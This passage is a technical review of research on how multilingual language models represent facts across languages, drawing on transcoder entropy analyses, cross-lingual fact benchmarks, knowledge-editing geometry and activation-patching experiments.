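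The most direct test is to train a model without English. For *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, researchers trained 12-layer models on text that was 90, 70, 50 or 20 percent English, with German, French, Arabic and Chinese sharing the rest equally. They trained another on those four languages alone. A *cross-layer transcoder* is a transcoder whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of several later layers as well as their own. For each feature $f$, the team took the texts that activated it, calculated the share $p_\ell(f)$ in each language, and computed the entropy

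$$H(f) = -\sum_{\ell} p_\ell(f)\log p_\ell(f)$$

This measure is zero for a feature that responds to only one language and highest for one that responds equally to all. In every mixture, its average was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again towards the end. The model without English showed the same pattern, peaking in layers 5 and 6.

High entropy alone isn't evidence against a pivot language. If a model translated all its input into English, its feature for the English word "flower" would respond to texts in all five languages and look multilingual. The model trained without English is more informative because it had no other dominant language to pivot through either. Its middle layers were just as multilingual, so shared structure doesn't require a pivot language. A model trained on 90 percent English might still use one, although some of the attribution graphs for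 that mixture had no group of English features in the late layers.

The study also reports that the overlap between English features and those of other languages rose from about 77 to 84 percent as the share of English grew. These figures are hard to interpret because the study counts a feature as belonging to a language only if at least half of the texts that activate it are in that language. Under this definition, two languages can almost never share a feature.

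To change the output language, the researchers set the late-layer features of one language to zero and added those of another, at the strengths they had in a translated prompt. This moved the right word in the new language much higher in the model's ranking, but making it rank first usually took further changes or a search for the right strength. The result fits both views, because the last layers might be putting a concept into words or translating from English. The models were also small, with at most 178 million parameters, although the features of Llama 3.2 1B showed a similar pattern across layers.

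### Grammar that English lacks

English nouns have no grammatical gender, so a model that reduced Spanish "la mesa" to "the table" would lose the noun's gender, which determines the form of the adjectives that follow. Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, looked for such grammatical information in Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B. They trained sparse autoencoders on the middle layer of each model, along with simple classifiers that detect properties such as gender, number and tense in 23 languages. They then identified the 32 features that most influenced each classifier.

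Up to half of these features were the same across languages, and one was among the most influential for gender in all 15 languages that have gender. When Brinkmann and colleagues removed every feature that mattered in at least two languages, the accuracy of the classifiers for Llama 3 fell to 61 percent, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered it to 67 percent. Activating a shared feature could also change the model's output, for instance by making it predict plural verbs in different languages.

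So even a model trained mostly on English has shared representations of things that English words don't express. Schut and colleagues concluded from the result for "le" and "du" that models process such words in the language of the prompt, but the choice of "le" could instead depend on shared features for masculine and singular. The lens would miss these features because no English word corresponds to them. Still, a model could represent gender in a shared form and recall facts in English.

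### A pivot or a near neighbour

The literal pivot and the concept space near English should give different results when English uses one word for two meanings. For example, German calls the country whose capital is Tbilisi "Georgien" and the American state whose capital is Atlanta "Georgia". A model that translated both names into the English word "Georgia" before recall should sometimes give a German speaker the wrong capital, while a model that passed through a concept would keep the two places apart, even if that concept were very close to the English word.

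Another way to tell the two explanations apart would be to subtract whatever favours "Vienna" over "Viena" from the middle layers as the model answers in Spanish, while leaving its representation of the city intact. The model should lose the answer if its last layers translate an English word, but should still answer "Viena" if the English word was only the closest match to that representation. None of the experiments above did this for facts, so the evidence is indirect.

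In *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026), 52.6 percent of the top words decoded from an audio model's middle layers were English and 38.5 percent were Chinese, although both the clips and the prompts were in English. Words for music appeared in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian at once. These results are more simply explained by a concept that the lens labels with whichever word is nearest than by the model translating English into Chinese in order to answer in English. The same explanation applies equally to "flower" in Llama 2.

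The English default that Qian and Scherrer found also looks different from a pivot. A pivot needs an English answer to translate, but this default takes effect before the sentence's content does. It seems to be an output setting that later layers can override. The researchers who trained the cross-layer transcoders suggest why English would be the default. They found that dominant languages had fewer frequently active features of their own, perhaps because a model needs no special signal to write in the language it writes most. This would also explain the preference for English when Schut and colleagues mixed two languages. A model can write in English by default and still look up facts in a form that belongs to no language.

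Multilingual models also represent English somewhat differently from monolingual ones. *Double Trouble* (2026) compared bilingual models with English-only models matched for either the amount of English or the number of training steps. In 32 comparisons, learning another language changed the positions of English concepts by more than those positions varied among English-only models. Different second languages could move the same concept in opposite directions. English and the other languages therefore influence each other, which fits neither a purely English workspace nor a perfectly neutral one.

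There is little support for the literal pivot view, in which a model produces an English word and then translates it. A looser version, in which languages share a representation shaped most by English, fits the results for English-heavy models well. It differs from the shared-store view only in degree. But most of this evidence concerns vocabulary and grammar, and the experiment on capitals doesn't distinguish between the two versions. Experiments that measure recall and translation as separate stages test facts more directly, and are discussed later with wrong answers. Both versions also assume that the same question in Spanish and in English leads to the same stored fact.

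## The view that facts are stored language by language

On the language-by-language view, a model often stores several copies of what looks like one fact. A model that answers "Paris" in English and "París" in Spanish was trained on many texts about the capital of France in both languages, and it may have stored the fact once for each. It would then be like the imaginary model with two tables of facts, which passes the tests described above that swap concepts and output languages. The two tables can match on France but differ on a village that only Spanish texts mention.

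To test this view, researchers have asked models about facts that probably appeared in only one language in the training data. Famous facts don't distinguish between the three views, because all three predict the right answer in both languages. Researchers have also used one language to change a fact in a model, then checked whether its answers in other languages changed too.

### Facts that only one Wikipedia covers

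Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt in German, has an article in the German Wikipedia but not in the English, Japanese or Hindi one. In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) built a test of 384 questions about topics like this. For each of 12 languages, they sampled 100 Wikipedia articles that had no counterpart in the other 11 and had at least 100 views in 2023. Google's Gemini wrote a question and answer from the opening sentences of each article. Human annotators removed general-knowledge questions, added missing context and checked the translations into the other languages. The models being tested had to answer from memory, and another model graded their answers.

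The *overall* score is the share of questions that a model answers correctly both in the source language, the one with the article, and in the target language. The *transfer* score leaves out facts that the model doesn't know even in the source language:

$$S_{\text{transfer}} = \frac{\text{number right in both source and target language}}{\text{number right in the source language}}$$

| Model | Overall (%) | Transfer (%) |
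|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o | 38.8 | 67.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4 | 60.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7 | 40.3 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 1.6 | 17.2 |

In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) compared twenty models on ECLeKTic and two other tests, and found that transfer between languages has clearly improved over time. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.6 overall on ECLeKTic, according to Google Research's announcement of the test.

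The leading models of early 2025 had transfer scores far above zero. The scores would have been close to zero if every fact stayed in the language in which the model learned it. However, they may overstate transfer, because a topic without an English Wikipedia article can still come up in English, for example on a film fans' forum. Goldman and colleagues assume that such mentions are rare, but they can't check the training text of commercial models. Researchers can fully control the languages in which a model sees a fact only by training it on invented facts, as in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), discussed in a later section.

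The transfer score can also make the barrier between languages look higher than it is. Models don't always give the same answer when someone repeats a question. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in a share $s$ of attempts, and that $s$ is the same in every language, so there is no barrier at all. By the formula of Bajpai and colleagues, its transfer score would be

$$\tau = \frac{\int_0^1 s^2\,p(s)\,ds}{\int_0^1 s\,p(s)\,ds}$$

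where $p(s)$ describes how the questions are distributed from hard to easy. If they are spread evenly, the result is $\tfrac{1}{3} \div \tfrac{1}{2}$, or 67 percent, which is about what the best models scored in 2025. A model can lose a third of its points just because it was lucky in the source language and unlucky in the target language.

To correct for this, Bajpai and colleagues asked each question ten times in each language and fitted a straight line through the origin to predict the success rate in the target languages from the rate in the source language. A model with no barrier between languages would have a slope of 1. The slope was about 0.82 for both sizes of GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, even though the transfer score rose from 53.5 for the 20-billion-parameter version to 61 for the 120-billion-parameter version. On this measure, the larger model recalled more facts but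 was no better at transferring them across languages. A slope of 0.82 still leaves a gap, but a much smaller one than a transfer score of 53.5 suggests.

Part of that gap closes when the model reasons in another language before it answers. In *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (Diskind, Trainin and colleagues, 2026), reasoning in the language of the question raised accuracy on ECLeKTic by 6 points, reasoning in English raised it by 9, and letting the model pick a language after considering where the fact came from raised it by 15. The language-by-language view easily explains the last result, since a model that reasons in German would gain access to its German entries. The benefit of English is harder to explain this way, because only 39 of the 384 questions came from English articles.

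*Skill Issue* (Cheng, Gaber and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for the known winning strategy in the game Nim. Two small models mentioned the strategy much less often when they played in Arabic or Hebrew, and most of the remaining mentions came from games in which the model had slipped into Latin script while reasoning. So the strategy was in the weights, but the models seldom retrieved it when they reasoned in Arabic or Hebrew. A later section covers how many wrong answers come from failures of this kind.

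### Asking about a country in its own language

Several models correctly answer Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic which country Rashed Al Shashai is from, but get it wrong in English, Hindi or Swahili. Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) tested for this pattern in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, using about 800 questions in 13 languages. They paired each language with one country, such as Greek with Greece and Swahili with Kenya, and asked which country a city, artist, athlete, landmark, festival or politician belongs to.

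They then compared two error rates. The associative rate $\mu_a$ covers questions asked in the language of the country concerned, such as a question in Nepali about a city in Nepal. The non-associative rate $\mu_n$ covers all others, such as the same question in English. From these they calculate a score for recall (FRS) and one for transfer (KTS):

$$\text{FRS} = \frac{3}{2}\left(\frac{1}{\mu_a + \mu_n + 1} - \frac{1}{3}\right), \qquad \text{KTS} = 2\left(\frac{1}{|\mu_a - \mu_n| + 1} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

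Both scores run from 0 to 1. A model that is equally bad in every language gets a perfect transfer score, so Aggarwal and colleagues combine the two scores in a harmonic mean, the X-FaKT score, which is high only if both scores are high.

| Model | Error in the country's language (%) | Error in other languages (%) | FRS | KTS | X-FaKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 2.4 | 9.9 | 0.835 | 0.862 | 0.848 |
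| Llama 3 8B | 4.6 | 25.8 | 0.649 | 0.651 | 0.650 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10.0 | 45.8 | 0.463 | 0.473 | 0.468 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 34.7 | 66.0 | 0.247 | 0.524 | 0.336 |

All 14 models made significantly more errors in the other languages. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that models often rely on language-specific memorization. But in their design, the right answer to every associative question is the country paired with the language of the question. A model that has no information about the city of Dharan can still correctly guess "Nepal" because the question is in Nepali. Such guesses lower $\mu_a$ and raise $\mu_n$, so some of the difference between them may be unrelated to where facts are stored.

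One of their examples also points to a different cause, misreading the name. Llama 3 70B correctly places Dijon in France when asked in English. When asked in Hindi, it reads the Devanagari spelling as "De Janeiro" and answers Brazil. The example is weak evidence about whether the model has a Hindi entry for Dijon, because the model never looked up the right city.

### Equal answers from separate copies

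Even when a model gives the right answer in two languages, it might have stored the fact twice. In *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2025) looked for such copies using CLIKE, a dataset they compiled. Diskind and colleagues describe it as a set of fact triples from the database Wikidata, written as sentences to complete in 13 languages.

They used *knowledge editing*, which changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to one factual question. Suppose a model names Paris as the capital of France in both English and Russian, and an experimenter edits it to answer "Lyon" in English. The Russian answer should also change if the model stores the fact once for both languages, but stay "Paris" if it stores the fact separately for each.

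Ifergan and colleagues found that consistent answers across languages don't necessarily come from a shared representation, so agreement between languages is weak evidence for a shared store of facts. According to the summary in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), edits also carried over better between languages with the same script.

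### How ROME writes a fact

Verma and colleagues investigated why edits carry over so unevenly. They edited Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B in English, German, Hindi, Urdu and Chinese, using three related methods. The simplest is ROME, short for "rank-one model editing", which treats an MLP layer as a key-value memory and changes only its second matrix, $W$. To make the model say that the capital of France is Lyon, it works as follows:

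1. It runs "France" through the model after various opening texts and averages the neuron activations at the subject's last token in the chosen layer. The result is the key $k_1$.
2. A numerical search finds a vector $v_1$ that would make the model answer "Lyon" if the MLP produced it at that position.
3. The MLP currently produces $Wk_1$, so the edit has to add the difference, $r_1 = v_1 - Wk_1$. Verma and colleagues call this the residual.
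4. ROME adds the following matrix to $W$:

$$\Delta W = r_1\,\frac{k_1^{\top} C^{-1}}{k_1^{\top} C^{-1} k_1}$$

Here $C$ is the average of $kk^{\top}$ over the keys from about 400,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. Multiplying by its inverse keeps the edit away from the directions most common in the keys of ordinary text, to disturb other facts as little as possible.

The matrix $\Delta W$ is a column vector times a row vector, which is what "rank-one" means. Whatever key reaches the layer, the edit can only add some multiple of $r_1$. For the English key that multiple is exactly 1, as intended. For $k_2$, the key that the same subject produces in another language, it is

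$$\alpha = u^{\top} k_2$$

where $u^{\top}$ is the row vector in $\Delta W$, the whole fraction to the right of $r_1$.

If "Frankreich" produced the same key as "France", $\alpha$ would be 1 and the edit would apply at full strength in German. If the two keys had nothing in common, $\alpha$ would be 0 and the edit would not change the layer's output for the German prompt.

The other two methods build on this one. MEMIT edits many facts at once and spreads the changes over several layers. AlphaEdit also blocks changes in the directions that existing keys use most.

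### What an English edit does in other languages

The clearest results come from AlphaEdit on CounterFact, a collection of facts paired with false new answers. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. *Efficacy* is the share of facts for which the new answer is more probable than the old one after the edit. The last two columns show how far the edit shifted the model towards the new answer, measured by the change in the log ratio of the two answers' probabilities.

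| Language of the question | Efficacy after an English edit (%) | Shift after an English edit | Shift after an edit in the same language |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.0 | 7.86 | 7.86 |
| German | 89.6 | 4.63 | 2.08 |
| Hindi | 58.7 | 0.29 | 0.82 |
| Urdu | 54.1 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| Chinese | 57.9 | 0.16 | 1.19 |

The edits had little effect on most Urdu answers, even though efficacy in Urdu was 54 percent. A typical edit multiplied the ratio of the new answer to the old one by about 2,600 in English, about 100 in German and only 1.2 in Urdu. Efficacy also counts facts for which the model already preferred the false answer in Urdu before the edit, and the small shift in Urdu indicates that many of the counted facts were of this kind.

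The German results are hard to reconcile with a strict version of the language-by-language view. An edit made in English shifted German answers more than twice as much as an edit made in German did. If the German answers came from a store that shared no weights with the English one, the English edit should not have changed them.

Editing in Urdu didn't work well either, so part of the poor result for Urdu arises because that language is hard to edit in at all. The English edit had about a quarter of the effect of the Urdu edit. The small shifts are also noisy. Editing in Chinese moved the Urdu answers by 0.71, slightly more than editing in Urdu did.

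The other two methods tell us less about transfer between languages because their edits often failed even in English, the language they were made in. ROME's efficacy was 50.8 percent in English, lower than its 72.6 percent in German, and MEMIT's was only 5.2 percent in English.

### The geometry of a failed edit

Because ROME's update has such a simple form, Verma and colleagues could calculate exactly how far an English edit falls short in another language. Suppose we made the same edit in Hindi. It would need to add a residual $r_2$ to the MLP's output for the Hindi key. The English edit adds $\alpha r_1$ instead, so what is missing is $r_2 - \alpha r_1$. To see where the shortfall comes from, split $r_2$ into a part along $r_1$ and a part at right angles to it:

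$$r_2 = \gamma r_1 + r_2^{\perp}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{r_1 \cdot r_2}{\lVert r_1 \rVert^2}$$

The squared length of the missing vector, relative to that of $r_1$, is then

$$\frac{\lVert r_2 - \alpha r_1 \rVert^2}{\lVert r_1 \rVert^2} = (\gamma - \alpha)^2 + \frac{\lVert r_2^{\perp} \rVert^2}{\lVert r_1 \rVert^2}$$

The symbols have the following meanings:

- $r_1$ is the change that the edit makes for the English key.
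- $r_2$ is the change that the other language would need.
- $\gamma$ is how much of $r_1$ the other language needs.
- $\alpha$ is how much of $r_1$ it receives.
- $r_2^{\perp}$ is the part of the needed change that points in a direction the English edit never supplies.

To illustrate with invented numbers, let $r_1$ have length 1 and $r_2^{\perp}$ length 0.9, with $\gamma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.4$. The relative gap is $(0.5 - 0.4)^2 + 0.9^2 = 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82$. Without any edit, $\alpha$ would be 0 and the gap would be $0.25 + 0.81 = 1.06$. The English edit has removed nearly as much of the gap as it can, but most of it remains. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.5 would only reduce the gap to 0.81.

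In Llama 3.1 8B, $\alpha$ for German peaked at about 0.4 near layer 12. For Hindi and Urdu it stayed below 0.08 in every layer. At layer 20, where Verma and colleagues made their ROME edits, $\alpha$ was 0.212 for German, 0.025 for Hindi and 0.015 for Urdu, so the Hindi key received a fortieth of the change that the English key did. The part at right angles was around 0.9 times the length of $r_1$ in all the languages.

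A small $\alpha$ means a subject has different keys in different languages, so Verma and colleagues tried to bring the keys closer together. They trained layers 16 to 25 on translated facts, rewarding the model when the activations for a subject resembled those for its translation more than those for other subjects. Then they repeated the ROME edits at layer 20.

| Target language | $\alpha$ before → after | $\lVert r_2^{\perp} \rVert / \lVert r_1 \rVert$ before → after | Efficacy before → after (%) |
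|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.212 → 0.858 | 0.913 → 0.861 | 72.6 → 61.2 |
| Hindi | 0.025 → 0.618 | 0.901 → 0.952 | 49.6 → 50.2 |
| Urdu | 0.015 → 0.517 | 0.882 → 0.941 | 46.7 → 59.2 |
| Chinese | 0.086 → 0.579 | 0.966 → 0.960 | 33.6 → 39.5 |

The training fixed the mismatch between keys but not the mismatch between the changes that the languages needed. Efficacy improved in Urdu and Chinese, barely changed in Hindi and fell in German. With AlphaEdit, it fell by 6 to 7 points in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese. The model's score on XNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, also fell by 4 to 8 points in every language.

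Verma and colleagues argue that alignment isn't enough because some mismatch remains, but their results suggest that the gap is only loosely connected to efficacy. If we put the averages from the table and the matching values of $\gamma$ into the formula, the gap for Urdu grows from about 0.81 to 0.97 after the training, although efficacy improved. The gap for German shrinks slightly, from 0.90 to 0.88, although efficacy dropped by 11 points. Across individual facts, the size of the gap correlated only weakly (coefficients between 0.10 and 0.22) with how much worse an English edit did than an edit in the target language. The formula correctly describes what happens at the edited layer, but later layers also strongly affect the answer.

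### Where a method writes and where a fact is stored

Defenders of a shared store can reply that an edit shows where the editing method changed the model, not where the model had stored the fact. Verma and colleagues accept this, citing an earlier finding by Hase and colleagues that the layer where a fact appears to be located isn't necessarily the best one to edit. They also say their results don't rule out shared multilingual representations.

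The reply is especially strong for Llama 3.1 8B. AlphaEdit and ROME changed layers between 16 and 20, more than ten layers after the average layer at which Hochman and colleagues found the subject's vector ready. Such an edit probably leaves the original lookup unchanged and adds a correction that overrides its result. The correction responds to the English key, so a model with a single entry for France could keep outputting "Paris" in Urdu because the Urdu key doesn't trigger the correction.

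Choosing a better layer doesn't remove the mismatch. For 82 facts, Verma and colleagues compared seven layers between 4 and 28 and picked the one with the smallest right-angled part for each fact and language. This lowered the average size of that part only to between 0.77 and 0.80. For Hindi, the best layer ranged from 4 to 24 depending on the fact.

A comparison within English is more revealing. For 21 facts, Verma and colleagues also calculated the changes needed for a differently worded English prompt and for a reversed sentence ("Y is the capital of X" instead of "The capital of X is Y"). The last column of the table gives the angle between $r_1$ and $r_2$ that follows from the two averages. An angle of 0° would mean that both prompts need a change in the same direction, and 90° that the two directions are unrelated.

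| Second prompt | $\gamma$ | $\lVert r_2^{\perp} \rVert / \lVert r_1 \rVert$ | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, reworded | 0.556 | 0.718 | 52° |
| English, turned round | 0.522 | 0.829 | 58° |
| German | 0.591 | 0.826 | 54° |
| Chinese | 0.400 | 1.031 | 69° |
| Hindi | 0.229 | 0.941 | 76° |
| Urdu | 0.190 | 0.920 | 78° |

A large right-angled part does not prove separate storage, because different wordings of a fact in English also produce one, and by the same reasoning each wording would need its own store. Much of the mismatch more likely comes from how ROME finds its residuals. The search in step 2 looks for any vector that produces the new answer, and it depends on the prompt and on the probability the model assigned to the old answer. Two searches can therefore find different vectors even if both prompts draw on the same memory.

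German hardly differs from a reworded English prompt in this comparison, so there is no sign of a language barrier between them. Chinese, Hindi and Urdu differ by more than rewording can explain. Only this extra mismatch in the geometric evidence supports the language-by-language view, and it comes from 21 facts in one model.

The same reply also limits what a successful edit can show. When an English edit changes a German answer, the model must be using the edited weights for questions in both languages. But training may still have left two copies of the old fact, both of which the edit now overrides. A successful edit can therefore show that two languages share a route through the model at a given layer, but not how many times the model stored the original fact.

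### Language or spelling

In these experiments, script often matters more than language. With Gemini 2.0 Pro, Goldman and colleagues measured a transfer score of only 23.5 from Portuguese to Japanese but 100 from German to Indonesian, though only 16 of the questions came from German articles. Indonesian uses the Latin alphabet but isn't related to German, English or Spanish, and facts transferred between it and those languages about as well as among them. Facts also transferred better between Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters, than from Japanese to other languages.

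Aggarwal and colleagues saw the same pattern. Their models did better in Turkish and Swahili, both written in Latin script, than the amount of training text in those languages would suggest. Errors in Hindi resembled those in Nepali, and errors in Russian resembled those in Ukrainian.

A simple explanation is that models store many facts under the spelling of a name. "Tobias Meister" is spelled the same in German and Indonesian, so it yields much the same tokens in both. The Japanese spelling uses different characters, which the model has to connect to the same man. Since models add a subject's attributes in the early layers, they may look up "Tobias Meister" before the two spellings share a representation. The model would then use one entry for German and Indonesian and another for Japanese, without having a separate store for any language.

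An experiment by Goldman and colleagues offers some support for this view. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash increasingly helpful hints. Telling it to use its knowledge from other languages raised the transfer score only from 62.3 to 64.4. Naming the source language raised it to 70.0, and adding the title of the Wikipedia article in its original spelling raised it to 75.8. When the prompt contained the relevant passage in the source language, the score was 96.0, so the model could readily use a German text to answer a Japanese question. The result for titles is less clear because a title can give away the answer, as "Tobias Meister" would in the question about Brad Pitt.

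Differences in script can't fully explain the results, because they should hinder transfer about equally in both directions. Facts from Hindi articles had an average transfer score of 78.6 and transferred especially well into Chinese and languages with Latin script, but transfer into Hindi averaged only 59.6. Perhaps English texts cover many of the Indian topics even where the English Wikipedia has no article.

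A better test would change the spelling but not the language, by asking Gemini the same Japanese questions with the names in Latin letters. If Gemini then recalled the facts it had missed, it must already have stored them under the Latin spelling. If it still couldn't recall them, the case for a separate Japanese store would be much stronger.

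## When the output language enters the recall of a fact

A model has to select an output language before it writes the answer, however it stores its facts. If fact and language can vary independently, there should be a stage at which the vector at the last token specifies what to look up but not yet the language of the answer. On the literal pivot view, the output language enters only after the model has found an English answer. On the shared-store view, it can enter earlier, as long as it doesn't affect the lookup.

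Fierro and colleagues looked for this stage in three models. XGLM (7.5 billion parameters, 32 layers) and EuroLLM (9 billion, 42 layers) are *decoder-only*, so a single stack of layers both processes the question and produces the answer. mT5-xl (3.7 billion) has a separate encoder for the question and a decoder for the answer. The questions came from mParaRel, a collection of Wikidata fact triples with sentence templates in 45 languages. They used English and ten other languages, and kept a fact if the model completed at least one of its templates correctly.

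### Three pairs of prompts

The experimenters copied the vector at the last token of an English prompt into the run for another prompt, at the same layer, and repeated this layer by layer. They used three kinds of pairs:

| What differs | Donor prompt | Receiver prompt | Receiver's answer without the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| relation and subject | "The capital of France is" | "The language spoken in Germany is" | "German" |
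| language and subject | "France's capital is" | "La capital de Alemania es" | "Berlín" |
| language and relation | "France's capital is" | "El idioma oficial de Francia es" | "francés" |

The all-English pair gave the result that Agarwal later found in newer models. Vectors from the middle layers made the model answer "Berlin", combining the donor's relation with the receiver's country, while those from later layers made it answer "Paris". The switch happened at the layers where the logit lens also shows the model adding the answer at the last token, so the answer wasn't present earlier in a form that the lens had missed.

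The pairs with a Spanish receiver show where the language fits in. Suppose that the later layers take whatever the copied vector lacks from the receiver's own prompt. Each possible content of the vector then predicts a different combination of answers:

| What the vector from "France's capital is" carries | Answer about Germany's capital | Answer about France's language |
|---|---|---|
| nothing relevant yet | "Berlín" | "francés" |
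| the relation | "Berlín" | "París" |
| the language | "Berlin" | "French" |
| the relation and the language | "Berlin" | "Paris" |
| the object, in no particular language | "París" | "París" |
| the object and the language | "Paris" | "Paris" |

Spanish spells the two cities "Berlín" and "París", so the accents show which language the model is answering in. If the model adds the relation first, then the output language and finally the object, the question about Germany should at some layers produce the English "Berlin" but never "París". The question about France's language should produce the Spanish "París" but never "French". An answer of "French" would mean that the model had added the output language before the relation, and "París" as the capital of Germany would mean that it had added the object before the output language.

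The next table shows the percentage of pairs for which EuroLLM produced each type of answer. The column headings use the Spanish examples, but each row covers many facts. Fierro and colleagues counted only answers that the two languages spell differently, since "Asia" could be either English or Spanish.

| Receiver's language | Germany's capital: "Berlin" | Germany's capital: "París" | France's language: "París" | France's language: "French" |
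|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 34.2 | 5.0 | 41.7 | 2.8 |
| Russian | 63.5 | 4.6 | 61.7 | 9.3 |
| Ukrainian | 62.5 | 6.9 | 66.0 | 2.3 |
| Arabic | 65.7 | 4.5 | 52.8 | 0.8 |
| Korean | 75.7 | 0.1 | 71.4 | 5.1 |
| Turkish | 25.4 | 0.2 | 56.9 | 4.5 |
| Vietnamese | 16.1 | 0.5 | 3.9 | 8.0 |

Answers that fit the order relation, language, object were far more common in every language except Vietnamese, which EuroLLM's training data didn't cover. XGLM showed the same order, though less clearly in Spanish, where 18.0 percent of answers were of the "París" type and 3.7 percent of the "French" type.

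Establishing the order requires both kinds of pairs. In the question about France's language, "París" could also come from a vector that already held the city in a language-neutral form, since both prompts are about France. But such a vector would also have produced "París" in the question about Germany, and the copied vector rarely did. The same result counts against a literal pivot, in which the model first finds the English answer "Paris" and only then looks up which language to use. A vector copied between those two steps should make the Spanish run translate "Paris" into "París".

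The result has limits. In Spanish, about two thirds of the pairs never produced "Berlin", possibly because the language and the object arrive too close together to tell apart for many facts, or because the vector does not work well in another prompt. The pairs also reuse facts. EuroLLM's 991 Korean pairs for the question about Germany draw on only 308 Korean facts, and the other question had 98 Korean pairs.

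### A request that still lacks a language

Fierro and colleagues conclude that the last token's vector acts as a function vector, such as "give the capital, in English", which the later layers apply to whatever subject the prompt contains. With $r$ for the relation, $q$ for the output language and $s$ for the subject, the decoder-only models seem to build the answer $w$ in two stages:

$$F_r \;\rightarrow\; F_{r,q}, \qquad w = F_{r,q}(s)$$

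An English request works on "Alemania", so the vector at that word must hold Germany's attributes in a form the request can use. For this reason, Fierro and colleagues describe the enrichment of the subject as language-independent. The experiment shows that the model represents these attributes in a compatible form for Spanish and English prompts. It doesn't show that the attributes came from the same entry in the weights, because the imaginary model with two tables of facts could produce the same result.

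The term "function vector" originally had a narrower meaning, which Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, explain. To find the vector for English-to-French translation, an experimenter writes prompts with several word pairs and a final English word to translate, then spoils copies of these prompts by shuffling the French words. For each attention head, the experimenter puts its average output from the intact prompts into a spoiled one and measures how much the probability of the right answer rises. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads that help most:

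$$v = \sum_{(\ell, j) \in A} \bar a_{\ell j}$$

Here $\bar a_{\ell j}$ is the average output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$, and $A$ is the set of selected heads. Fierro and colleagues apply the term to the whole vector at the last token because it has the same kind of effect.

Function vectors in the narrower sense can also include a language. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) made one vector from English examples of antonyms and another from French examples, then added each to Llama 3.1 70B as it responded to "salty". The English vector raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The French vector favoured "su" and "dou", which begin "sucré" and "doux", French words for "sweet". They then chose a different set of heads, whose outputs were similar for the same relation regardless of the question's language or format. A vector from these heads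 raised the probability of "sweet" by 54 points even when the examples were French.

So the same model contains the relation both with and without a language attached. The two forms came from different heads, and the top five heads for each form did not overlap in any of the four models tested. But the heads were at similar depths, which complicates the idea that a single request starts without a language and gains one a few layers later. Both forms may coexist, with the last token's vector reflecting whichever heads have contributed most so far. The push towards French was also negligible in the smaller models.

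### Why mT5 differs

In mT5, the question about Germany's capital produced "Berlin"-type answers in 20 to 38 percent of pairs, depending on the language, and hardly any "París"-type answers. The language therefore arrives before the object, as in the other two models. The question about France's language produced very few mixed answers of either kind. "París"-type answers, which indicate that the relation is present without the language, did not exceed 6.3 percent in any language. The relation was present at the last token in about layers 15 to 21, and the language arrived in about layers 15 to 19, so Fierro and colleagues conclude that the two arrive at about the same time.

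They attribute this to the model's architecture. The encoder finishes processing the question before the decoder starts, and every decoder layer can use the same encoder output, so extracting the relation early has no advantage. In a decoder-only model, the vectors for the question's words are still changing from layer to layer while the last token draws information from them. The model may learn to extract each piece of information at the layer where it is clearest, which is earlier for the relation than for the language.

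This explanation is plausible, but one encoder-decoder model can't confirm it, since mT5 also differs from the others in size and training data. Nor does simultaneous arrival show that relation and language are inseparable, because they could reach the last token in the same layers and still be encoded in different directions. Fierro and colleagues leave that question open. In mT5, answers of the "French" type were more common than those of the "París" type in every language, which would fit the language arriving slightly before the relation.

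### Translation seems to reverse the order

The order of relation, language and object mostly agrees with the translation experiments by Dumas and colleagues, even though the output language came before the concept in those experiments. In a request to translate "citron" into Italian, the French word corresponds to the subject, "translate into Italian" to the relation, and "limone" to the object. The concept that arrives late in translation corresponds to the object in factual recall, which also arrives after the language. Factual recall differs only in having an earlier stage with a relation but no language, which Dumas and colleagues couldn't have seen because all their prompts asked for a translation.

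If this is right, models should have a representation of the request to translate that isn't tied to one language, and Laiyk and colleagues found one in three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. They made function vectors from translations into only French, German or Spanish, then added them to prompts that ended in an English word. The correct translations moved up the models' rankings in ten languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. For the word "password", Llama 3.2 3B gave more probability to Spanish "contraseña", Czech "heslo" and the Chinese and Japanese equivalents. The ranking measure is generous, because a word that climbs from rank 10,000 to rank 5,000 counts as a large improvement but is still very unlikely to be the model's output. Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, found a similar division for whole sentences, with mostly different attention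 heads handling the target language and the meaning.

These results show that the operation and the language can be separated in translation, but not that the model works out the operation first. In Llama 2, Dumas and colleagues found no information about the translation task at the last token until just before the output language appeared. Their prompt of word pairs labelled "Deutsch" and "Italiano" names the languages but only implies the operation, so the model may work out both together. In contrast, "La capital de Alemania es" names the relation and only implies the output language. The order may therefore depend on whether the prompt states or implies each one.

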